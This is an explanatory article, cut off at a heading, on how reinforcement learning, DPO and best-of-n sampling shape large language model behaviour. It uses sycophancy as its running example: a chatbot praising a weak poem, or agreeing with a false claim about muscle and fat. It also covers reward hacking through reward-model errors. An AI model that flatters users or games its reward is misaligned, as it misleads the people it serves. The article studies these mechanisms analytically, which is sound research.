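# What reinforcement learning contributes to explaining large language model behaviour

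## Which training steps does "reinforcement learning" refer to?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of training methods in which a system produces some behaviour, a reward function scores it, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, apply RL late in training. By then the model has spent most of its training predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, and it has usually been trained to imitate example answers as well. The best-known variety is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the score comes from a model of which answers people prefer. OpenAI named RLHF as its training method when it announced ChatGPT. Since about 2024, developers have also used RL heavily on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics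 and coding.

RL has also become a stock explanation for what chatbots do. Someone shows a chatbot a mediocre poem, the chatbot calls it moving, and a friend remarks that "it flatters you because of RLHF". That may well be right, but the remark could refer to any of five things:

- The people who compared answers for the developer preferred the flattering ones.
- The raters had no such taste, but the reward model, a second model that predicts their choices, scores flattery too highly anyway.
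- The scores were reasonable, and the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the chatbot, pushed on them too hard or in a lopsided way.
- The prompts and environments in the training set gave flattery an opening, for instance because many users asked for opinions on their own work and few asked anything with a checkable answer.
- The model that RL started from already flattered people, having picked up the habit from its pretraining text or from example answers.

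Each reading implies a different remedy. New instructions for the raters would not fix a habit that came from pretraining text, and a better reward model would not fix a poor choice of prompts. Telling the readings apart requires some knowledge of the training steps and their order.

### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Suppose a user writes, "I wrote this poem for my sister's wedding. Is it good enough to read out?" A flattering answer would be that the poem is beautiful and needs no changes. A candid answer would be that the opening works but the second verse loses its rhythm, with a suggested fix. The example and its numbers are invented, but the training steps are standard.

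Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Nathan Lambert's *RLHF Book* (2026), a textbook on these methods, illustrates this with Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about a governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and a deadline in online gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built on Llama 3.1, completes the same words in two sentences and stops. A base model given the wedding poem might add another verse, or write a thread of forum replies, some gushing and some blunt. Gushing and blunt replies therefore both have some probability already, and how much depends on the text the model learned from.

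Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective but changes the data to example conversations. The loss normally covers only the tokens of the answer, not the user's question. If the examples contain candid criticism of people's writing, training makes each token of that criticism more likely in similar contexts. SFT supplies answers to imitate, without comparing answers or marking any as ones to avoid.

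Whoever writes the training examples directly influences the model's tone. People wrote most of the examples for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became the template. The standard recipe at that time used on the order of 10,000 examples. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them synthetic, and GPT-4o was among the models that wrote them. An assistant trained on such examples can pick up the manner of another company's model without any RL.

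Suppose the fine-tuned model gives the flattering answer 40% of the time and the candid one 60%. From this stage on, researchers call the model the *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

### Reward modelling

The developer now collects comparisons. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. (InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and each ranking yielded every possible pair.) Say that 73 raters in 100 prefer the flattering answer. The usual way to turn such choices into a score for a single answer is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

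$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A score difference of 1 gives $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so scores of 1.5 for the flattering answer and 0.5 for the candid one would reproduce the raters' split. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would too, because only the difference matters.

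The reward model is a language model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned one, with an extra layer that outputs a single number, the score $r(x,y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Training lowers the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the whole set of comparisons, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. Each step raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected answer's where the gap is too small or the rejected answer scores higher.

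The phrase "human feedback" obscures the reward model's role. When raters split 73–27 in favour of the flattering answer, the reward model scores that answer higher every time, and the minority's preference only narrows the margin. The reward model also scores answers that no rater saw, using whatever features separated preferred answers from rejected ones in the data. These features may include agreement with the user, warmth or length. A reward model can therefore depart from its raters' judgements even when those judgements are sensible.

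### Policy optimisation

An RL algorithm then adjusts the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

averaged over the training prompts. The left-hand term is the expected score of the policy's own responses. The right-hand term, the KL penalty, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before RL. The number $\beta$ sets the optimisation pressure: a larger $\beta$ shrinks the penalty, so that reward counts for more. Many works, the RLHF Book included, write $\beta$ in front of the penalty itself, and their large $\beta$ is a small one here.

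The penalty exists because the reward model is an approximation, and a policy that drifts far enough from ordinary answers can produce badly written text that still scores well. Developers vary in how strictly they apply it. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of Ai2's small OLMo 2 1B model, used a penalty coefficient of only 0.01 in its RL stages. According to *Reasoning Training & Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter from an earlier web edition of the RLHF Book, several reasoning models, including Magistral and Open-Reasoner-Zero, were trained without the penalty.

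The usual optimisers are policy-gradient methods. The policy writes a response to a training prompt (a *rollout*), the reward model scores it, and the algorithm subtracts a baseline, which is an estimate of the score to expect on that prompt. The remainder is the advantage $A$, and the change to the policy's weights $\theta$ has the form

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

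The update finds the direction in which a small change of weights would make the response more probable. It moves the weights that way if the response beat the baseline and the opposite way if it fell short, with a larger step for a larger gap. Even a poor response gains probability if it beats the baseline. The update contains no information about what a better answer would have been. It also acts directly only on responses that the policy produced, so a candid answer that the policy never writes receives no reward.

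The two best-known algorithms differ in where the baseline comes from. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual choice in early RLHF, trains a further model, the value function, to predict at every token how much reward is still to come. Its baseline, and hence the credit it assigns, can differ from one token to the next. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced and which is especially common in reasoning work, does without the extra model. It samples a group of $G$ answers to one prompt and compares each with the rest:

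$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose two of the four rollouts for the wedding poem are flattering and score 1.5, and the other two are candid and score 0.5. The mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the flattering answers get an advantage of +1 and the candid ones get −1. The candid answers become less likely even though their scores were positive. If all four rollouts had been flattering and scored 1.5, every advantage would have been zero and the prompt would not have changed the policy.

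GRPO also gives every token of a response the same advantage, so the opening pleasantries become more or less likely along with the judgement that follows them. Both algorithms clip their updates, so once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the intended direction, they stop using that batch of data to push it further.

Details like these can affect a model's behaviour. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which almost all the answers score alike, so a variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division. If a habit came from such a detail, studying the raters or the reward model would not reveal the source.

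### Where the reward comes from

The update works the same way whatever produced the reward. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, put RLHF, training on AI feedback and training on checkable answers into one formal framework and conclude that the methods differ mainly in what the reward means, and much less in the algorithm. So a reader learns little from "trained with RL" without also knowing what the reward was.

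In training on AI feedback, a language model ranks the candidate answers instead of human raters. This cuts the cost of labelling but introduces the judge's own biases, such as a preference for its own output. Written principles are included in the judge's instructions. Under a widely used judging prompt reproduced in the RLHF Book, the judge must consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, and give no weight to length. A judge also instructed not to overpraise work might well pick the candid answer about the poem. The book counts Constitutional AI, the method Anthropic developed for its Claude models, as a use of RLHF, which shows how loosely people use the word "human" in that term.

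Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a checking function that returns a positive reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise. The Tülu 3 team coined the name in 2024. They first considered "ground truth rewards", but that name did not suit programming tasks, which have tests to pass and no single true answer. No checking function can verify whether a wedding poem is good enough, so RLVR does not reward or punish flattery about the poem, although training on mathematics may still change how a model talks about poems. The reward usually depends on more than correctness. The RLHF Book's earlier chapter lists reasoning models whose developers added small rewards for using the right format or staying in one language, and others with penalties for length.

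In standard RLHF, an episode consists of one prompt, one response and one score, and the response does not affect the next prompt. When a model can use tools to search the web or run commands, the result of each action enters its context and influences what it does next. A coding agent may read some files, edit one, run the tests, read the failures and try again, and receive a reward only at the end. Pan and colleagues attribute the difficulty of assigning credit to this sparseness and describe step-level rewards as a denser alternative. With a single final reward, the update strengthens every action in a successful episode, whether sensible or accidental. The environment matters as much as the scoring rule, because the available files, permissions and tests determine which routes to the reward exist.

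Commercial assistants combine several of these sources. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its ChatGPT models. OpenAI fine-tunes a pretrained base model on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models", then runs RL with reward signals from a variety of sources. These signals reflect, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour), and whether users like them. The choice of signals and their relative weights shape the outcome. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the company believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal. Adding a signal can therefore change a model's behaviour even when the older signals stay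 the same, because it reduces their relative influence.

### DPO and best-of-n

Two methods often go by the name of RLHF although neither runs the loop of sampling, scoring and updating. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same pairs of answers and the same penalised objective. That objective has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, the solution expresses the reward through the policy, as $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt. Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula and the constants cancel, which leaves a loss on the policy alone:

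$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

In the wedding poem example, where the flattering answer is $y_c$, DPO raises the probability of that answer relative to the candid one without using a separate reward model. In practice, DPO often lowers the absolute probability of both answers, but it lowers that of the rejected answer more. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to responses that don't appear in the data.

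Writers disagree about whether direct preference optimization (DPO) counts as RL. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, presents it as training "without reinforcement learning". The RLHF Book treats it as another route to the solution of the RLHF problem, and notes that "RLHF" has become a colloquial name for several overlapping approaches. Both usages are defensible, but the mechanism differs. In plain DPO, the preference pairs are fixed before training starts and were often written by other models, so training never scores the outputs the policy produces as it changes. (Online variants narrow this difference by generating new pairs during training.) If a model's only preference training was plain DPO, its flattery therefore does not fit an explanation in which the policy found flattery by trial and error, was rewarded for it and then did it more.

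Best-of-n changes no weights. The system draws $n$ responses, scores each with a reward model and shows the user the highest-scoring one. If a policy flatters 40% of the time, the chance that at least one of four draws is flattering is $1 - 0.6^4 \approx 0.87$. If the reward model always prefers flattery, users would see it 87% of the time instead of 40%, and the whole increase would come from the reward model. Researchers often report best-of-n as a baseline beside RLHF, which may be how it came to share the name. If the developer then fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring responses, the procedure becomes rejection sampling, which is SFT on data chosen by a reward model.

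### The stages of Olmo 3

Most companies publish only outlines of how they train their models, but Ai2 releases the data, code and intermediate checkpoints of its Olmo models. One of these, Olmo 3 Think, writes out its reasoning before it answers and comes in versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the following stages in the model's training.

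| Stage | Data | Source of the training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens, including web text and scientific PDFs | The next token |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens, weighted towards code, mathematics and question answering | The next token |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion tokens (7B) or 100 billion (32B) | The next token |
| SFT | About 2.3 million examples | Example answers, many by the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 |
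| DPO | 200,000 pairs | Answers by a strong model over answers by a weak one |
| RL | Roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and chat | Checking programs and a language model as judge |

The friend's remark about RLHF is hard to match to anything in this table. The Olmo team made the preference pairs without human comparisons, using answers by Qwen 3 32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as the chosen ones and answers by the far smaller Qwen 3 0.6B as the rejected ones. They report that further imitation of the larger model's reasoning had made Olmo worse, whereas the contrast with bad answers made it better. The RL stage builds on GRPO and takes its scores from programs and a model. Human preferences between answers influence the training, if at all, only through the other models that Ai2 used.

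The base model, too, has been trained on instruction data and reasoning traces, which Ai2 deliberately included in midtraining to prepare for later stages. Evidence that the base model could already do something therefore does not show that ordinary web text was enough to teach it. To study RL without SFT or DPO in between, Ai2 also trained a set of RL-Zero models by applying RL directly to the base model, and it removed anything from their RL data that overlapped with the earlier stages.

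Scores for each checkpoint roughly show what each stage contributed. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the 7B Think model scored 67.8 after SFT, 75.1 after DPO and 75.2 after RL, so nearly all of the gain came with DPO. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, it scored 77.9, 75.9 and 88.2, so the gain came with RL. RL might still have produced the coding gain if it had come earlier. Each stage starts from the model the previous stage produced, and Ettinger and colleagues argue that their preference stage primes the model for RL.

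Training pipelines also branch. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop Olmo 3, reports that the Instruct version also starts from the SFT stage on reasoning traces, because this improved its mathematics and code without lengthening its output. Instruct answers without visible reasoning, even though it was trained to imitate many long reasoning traces.

SFT and RL are even harder to separate when developers use rollouts as fine-tuning data. DeepSeek alternated between the two when training R1, the model that popularised RLVR, according to the RLHF Book. It first took more than 100,000 reasoning samples from R1-Zero, an earlier model trained with RL, filtered them heavily and fine-tuned a base model on them. It then ran large-scale RL on reasoning problems. When this training was close to convergence, DeepSeek sampled responses from the model, kept the best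 and fine-tuned on about 800,000 of them, three quarters for reasoning problems and one quarter for general queries. A last round of RL combined verifiable rewards with preference reward models. A habit that RL had made common in R1-Zero could therefore have passed to the finished R1 through imitation.

The effects of reinforcement learning could also pass from one company's model to another's. Some of the example answers in Olmo 3's SFT stage came from R1, so phrasing that DeepSeek's rewards favoured could appear in Olmo 3 before Ai2 did any reinforcement learning on the model.

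## What does optimising a reward change in principle?

People who say a chatbot flatters people "because of RLHF" assume that rewarding a behaviour makes it more common. If training reached the exact optimum of the penalised objective on every prompt, a short formula would give the size of the increase. Actual training runs fall short of that optimum, sometimes by a lot, but the ideal case is enough to settle some common arguments about what a reward can do.

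### The ideal solution

For each prompt $x$, the policy that maximises the penalised objective from the previous section is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

This is the same reweighting that DPO relies on.

The proof, which *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives in compact form, takes only a few lines. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r = \frac{1}{\beta}\big[\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \log Z\big]$. Put this into the objective for any policy $\pi$ and the reference terms cancel:

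$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \frac{1}{\beta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;=\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log Z \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and it equals zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are identical. So $\pi^*$ is the only optimum, and maximising the penalised reward means moving the policy as close as possible to $\pi^*$.

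As in the Bradley-Terry model, only the difference between two rewards matters:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\; e^{\beta\,(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}$$

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) draws two consequences from this ratio. First, the ratio between two responses' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards, so with a very weak penalty the optimum may put nearly all its probability on a single answer. Second, two responses with equal rewards keep their original probability ratio, however weak the penalty. In RLVR, correct answers often all earn the same reward, so a correct solution that was originally a hundred times rarer than another would stay that much rarer.

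For an agent that acts in several steps, the same reweighting applies to each action, but an estimate of the reward still to come replaces $r$. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes this version.

### When does a behaviour become more common?

A behaviour such as agreeing with the user covers many different responses. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive what happens to the whole group. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if a response shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Their Theorem 1 states that

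$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\; e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}$$

The left side is the change in how often the behaviour occurs. To get the right side, note that the new rate is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g\,e^{\beta r}]/Z$ and that $Z$ is itself $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{\beta r}]$. Subtracting the old rate leaves the definition of a covariance, divided by $Z$. Since $Z$ is positive, the behaviour becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with the weight $e^{\beta r}$ among the responses of the starting policy. (Shapira and colleagues call this the base policy. It is whatever model RL starts from, which is usually a fine-tuned assistant and not the base model that comes out of pretraining.)

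One of the test prompts in their paper asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and the user adds that they think the answer is yes. It is no. Suppose the starting policy agrees with the user 30% of the time and corrects them 70% of the time, and that agreement earns a reward of 1 and correction a reward of 0. (These numbers are invented.) At $\beta = 1$ the weights are $e \approx 2.72$ and 1, so agreement rises to

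$$\frac{0.3 \times 2.72}{0.3 \times 2.72 + 0.7 \times 1} \approx 0.54$$

The covariance formula gives the same answer. For a yes-or-no behaviour with starting rate $p$ and only two reward values, the covariance is $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the weights, here $0.21 \times 1.72 \approx 0.36$. Dividing by $Z$, which is about 1.52, gives an increase of about 0.24, so the rate rises from 0.30 to 0.54. At $\beta = 2$ the weight on agreement is 7.39 and the rate reaches 76%.

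Optimising a reward can make agreement more common even if the reward doesn't depend on agreement, as long as agreement is correlated with something the reward does depend on. Suppose 80% of agreeing answers and 30% of corrections are warm before RL, and a warm tone earns one extra unit of reward. At $\beta = 2$, agreement rises from 30% to about 47%. The share of agreement among warm answers doesn't change, nor does the share among cool ones, because answers of the same tone earn the same reward. A rise in flattery after RL is therefore weak evidence that anybody preferred flattery itself, or that any reward model rewarded it directly.

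When the optimisation pressure is weak, the frequency of a behaviour changes by roughly $\beta$ times the behaviour's covariance with the reward itself. The behaviour therefore becomes more common if responses with it score higher on average than those without it. In the paper's measurements, public reward models scored agreement higher on a sizeable minority of prompts. Over a set of prompts, the overall change is the average of the changes on each prompt, so a behaviour can become more common on some prompts and less common on others.

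### Rare behaviours

RL can cause most instances of a behaviour that the model could already produce before RL. People sometimes cite that earlier ability as evidence that RL wasn't the cause. Suppose the starting policy agrees with the false claim only 0.1% of the time. At $\beta = 2$ the optimum raises this to about 0.7%, which few users would notice. At $\beta = 10$ the weight on agreement is about 22,000, and the rate becomes 96%. The starting model already had the behaviour in both cases, but at $\beta = 10$ almost every instance that users see after training is due to the reward.

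The optimum multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{\beta\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward, so it adds $\beta\Delta$ to the log-odds. Raising the probability of agreement from 0.1% to 50% requires a $\beta\Delta$ of about 7, and starting from one in a million requires about 14. Each further thousandfold drop in the starting probability adds only about 7 to the required $\beta\Delta$.

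Shapira and colleagues remark that amplification effectively vanishes when the starting policy is confident, because $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero. This holds under moderate pressure but not at $\beta = 10$ in the example, where $p(1-p)$ is about 0.001 but the difference in weights is large enough to more than make up for it.

A response with a starting probability of exactly zero stays at zero, because multiplying it by any weight still gives zero, and any policy that gave it some probability would have an infinite KL penalty. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes the limit of unbounded $\beta$ as plain reward maximisation among the responses that the reference model can produce. Language models compute token probabilities with the softmax function, which never outputs an exact zero, so strictly speaking almost no response is out of reach. In practice, sampling sets the limit,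 because training cannot reward a response that is never sampled. The dispute over whether RL can teach new abilities centres on how much this restricts it.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n shifts behaviour in much the same way. If every agreeing answer outscores every correction, choosing the best of four responses raises agreement from 30% to $1 - 0.7^4 \approx 76\%$, coincidentally about the same as for $\beta = 2$. Shapira and colleagues prove a companion theorem in which $n\,U^{n-1}$ replaces the weight $e^{\beta r}$, where $U$ is the response's reward quantile, the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher. In the example, agreeing answers occupy the quantiles from 0.7 to 1, and integrating $4U^3$ over that range again gives $1 - 0.7^4$.

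The quantile depends only on how responses rank. If agreement started at 30% and scored just 0.01 higher, best-of-n with four draws would still select it 76% of the time, whereas the exponential weight at $\beta = 2$ would raise it only to 30.4%. Best-of-n is the weaker of the two methods for rare behaviours. If agreement started at 0.1%, four draws would select it only 0.4% of the time, and matching the 96% of the $\beta = 10$ case would take about 3,100 draws.

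How close best-of-n comes to the optimum depends on the measure. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) uses win rate, the chance that a best-of-n answer outscores one from the starting policy. This win rate is $n/(n+1)$, which is within one percentage point of the best possible for the same KL divergence. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) compares average reward instead, and in its example best-of-n stays clearly below the optimum until $n$ reaches about 50. The two results are compatible because win rate doesn't measure how much higher the winning answers score.

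Researchers can also estimate the ideal optimum without training a policy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) sampled 8,192 responses per prompt from a reference policy and weighted each by $e^{\beta r}$. As the number of comparisons used to train the reward model grew, the gain in true reward followed the same kind of curve as it did under best-of-n. This kind of estimate omits responses too rare to appear in the sample.

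### Training as Bayesian updating

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by a likelihood and rescales the result to give a posterior. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats it as an actual Bayesian update, in which the starting policy is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the likelihood, and the ideal policy is the posterior. The paper puts $\beta$ on the penalty, so raising it has the opposite effect to raising $\beta$ here.

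Their appendix introduces an event, "optimality", whose probability given a response is $e^r$, with rewards shifted so that none exceeds zero. In the muscle example, with $\beta = 1$, agreement then has a reward of 0 and correction a reward of −1, so the event has probability 1 given agreement and about 0.37 given correction. By Bayes' rule, the probability of agreement given optimality is $0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.37) \approx 0.54$, as before. The "evidence" here concerns only which answers score well and has no bearing on muscle or fat.

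Korbak and colleagues use this reading to argue that RL is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Pure reward maximisation would make a model produce only its top-scoring text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Like penalised RL, some non-RL methods steer a model towards a target distribution, and they gave comparable results. Korbak and colleagues conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches a target distribution rather than because it maximises reward.

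This conclusion doesn't seem to rule out the reward as a cause when a model misbehaves, because the reward helps define the target. The distinction they draw between two kinds of failure is more useful for explaining behaviour. A developer can specify the wrong target, or specify a good one and approximate it badly. If reweighted samples from the starting policy are as flattering to users as the trained model's outputs, the reward and the starting policy are enough to explain the flattery. If the trained model's outputs are far more flattering, the optimisation is worth investigating.

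*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the mathematics but regards such limiting results as only suggestive of what happens in practice. Korbak and colleagues call their own proposal preliminary and say it offers little guidance on choices such as how strong to make the penalty.

### Where training departs from the ideal

Developers often stop training early, sometimes once the policy has reached a set KL divergence from its starting point. *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats early stopping as a form of regularisation to which explicit penalties often add little. Early stopping limits some changes in behaviour more than others. In the muscle example, moving agreement from 30% to 54% takes a KL divergence of about 0.12 nats (the natural-logarithm unit), and moving it from 0.1% to 96% takes about 6.4. A run that stopped at 1 nat on this prompt could make the first change but not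 the second.

Rare behaviours are also slow to start. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. Reward variance is low when the policy's likely responses all score about the same. If responses with and without a behaviour differ in reward by one unit, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the behaviour's probability. This is 0.21 for a behaviour at 30% and 0.001 for one at 0.1%. If these variances held for every training prompt, the guaranteed minimum time would be about six times longer for the rare behaviour.

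The actual delay can be much longer than the minimum. A toy policy with one parameter that sets the odds of agreement, trained on exact gradients without a penalty, needs about 280 times as long to reach 50% agreement from 0.1% as from 30%. Real training estimates gradients from samples, and at 0.1% a group of 16 rollouts would include at least one agreeing answer only 1.6% of the time. In the other groups all the scores would be equal, which would give GRPO no learning signal.

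Experiments support the effect of reward variance. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) found, with the small older models GPT-2 and T5-base, that RL had limited impact on the rewards of inputs where reward varied little at the start. Razin and colleagues found, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, that training on an imperfect reward model could work better than training on the true reward if the imperfect one spread the scores of the policy's responses more widely. So two reward models that rank every answer identically can produce quite different models after the same amount of training.

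A second departure from the formula arises because a language model uses one set of weights for all prompts and responses, while the formula treats a policy as a table with a separate entry for every response to every prompt. As Korbak and colleagues point out, the ideal posterior may be a distribution that the network cannot represent. Training on one prompt can also change the model's responses to others. If training rewarded praise for users' poems and included no prompts about physiology, the formula would predict no change in the answer about muscle and fat, but the same update might well make the model more agreeable there too. Finding no reward gap on the prompt where a behaviour appears is therefore not enough to rule out RL as the cause, since the gap may lie in other prompts.

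Training runs in rounds, and each round samples from the policy produced by the previous one. An answer that has gone from 0.1% to 0.7% appears seven times as often in the next batch. If the penalty refers to a fixed starting model, the optimum does not move and the rounds only help the policy reach it. Some developers, however, periodically reset the reference to the current policy. Each reset applies the exponential weight again, so if every round reaches its optimum, $k$ rounds at $\beta$ equal one round at $k\beta$. Five rounds at the mild pressure of $\beta = 2$ would take agreement from 0.1% to 0.7%, 5%, 29%, 75% and finally 96%.

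How a model is trained towards an optimum can matter as well as the optimum itself. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with a single run under a weaker penalty. The reward model's scores were equivalent, as the formula predicts, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets, which the formula cannot explain.

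The choice of algorithm can change the optimum. According to *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025), the policies GRPO settles on do not follow the exponential formula, and dividing rewards by their standard deviation in effect multiplies the penalty by that same number. In the example, where the rare behaviour has a rate of 0.1%, the standard deviation is about 0.03, so the pressure on that behaviour would be about thirty times stronger than the nominal $\beta$ suggests. Removing the penalty entirely also has a different effect from making it very small. With a tiny penalty and equal rewards, correct solutions keep their original proportions at the optimum. With no penalty, the policy in the theoretical model of *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) collapses onto whichever valid strategies were most probable at the start.

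Strong pressure also creates a problem in the formula itself, not only in practice. The exponential weight grows so fast that a few very high-scoring responses can determine the outcome. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which this reverses the direction of change. As an illustration, suppose the reward for agreement stays at 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the other 1% score 3. Corrections still score far lower on average. Agreement rises from 30% to 49% at $\beta = 1$, then falls to 39% at $\beta = 2$ and to under 10% at $\beta = 3$, as the high-scoring corrections become more frequent. These corrections make up only 0.7% of the starting policy's answers, so a training run that rarely sampled them could keep increasing agreement where the formula predicts a fall. Comparing average rewards reliably predicts the direction of change under weak pressure, but would give the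 wrong sign under strong pressure in this example.

The high-scoring exceptions may also owe their scores to errors in the reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a reward that equals true quality plus an error. If large errors are rare enough (light-tailed), relaxing the KL penalty leads to policies of ever higher true quality. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while doing no better than the starting model, even with the KL penalty. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, though they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

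## How can reinforcement learning be tested against other explanations?

The formulas in the previous section start from a known policy and a known reward, and predict the behaviour that results. People who try to explain a finished chatbot have to work backwards from the behaviour to its cause. Suppose a company's new chatbot flatters users more than its predecessor did. RL is one candidate, and there are at least six others:

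- The pretraining text may have changed, with more gushing forum replies and fewer blunt ones.
- The example answers in supervised fine-tuning may have been flattering. If another model wrote them, the new one picked up the habit by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.
- The company may have added a request for warmth to the system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes every conversation and that users usually can't see.
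- The new model may be larger, and better at working out what a user hopes to hear.
- The RL algorithm may have a fault that changes behaviour in a way the reward doesn't explain, such as GRPO's extra weight on prompts where almost all answers score alike.
- If the evidence is a test score, the test questions may have leaked into the training data.

Distillation is an easily overlooked source of a model's opinions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Yang Liu, Shaoyang Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to favour one demographic group's answers to survey questions, then used those models as teachers for smaller ones. The students acquired the teachers' leanings even when the distillation data contained no explicit opinion questions. So reading the example answers a model was trained on may not reveal where it got an opinion.

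### Four claims

"RL made it flattering" can mean any of four things, each harder to establish than the last:

1. The trained model flatters more than some other model.
2. The RL stage raised the rate of flattery.
3. A particular reward, such as users' thumbs-up clicks, raised it.
4. The model would not have become flattering without RL.

Anyone with access to two finished models can check claim 1, but any of the causes listed above could explain the difference. Testing claim 2 requires copies of one model from before and after the RL stage. Testing claim 3 requires a second RL run that differs only in its reward, because an RL stage also brings its own prompts and algorithm and a lot of further training. Claim 4 depends on what the developer would have done instead. "Without RL" could mean stopping after SFT or doing more SFT toward the same goals, which might have produced an equally flattering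 model.

### Comparing checkpoints

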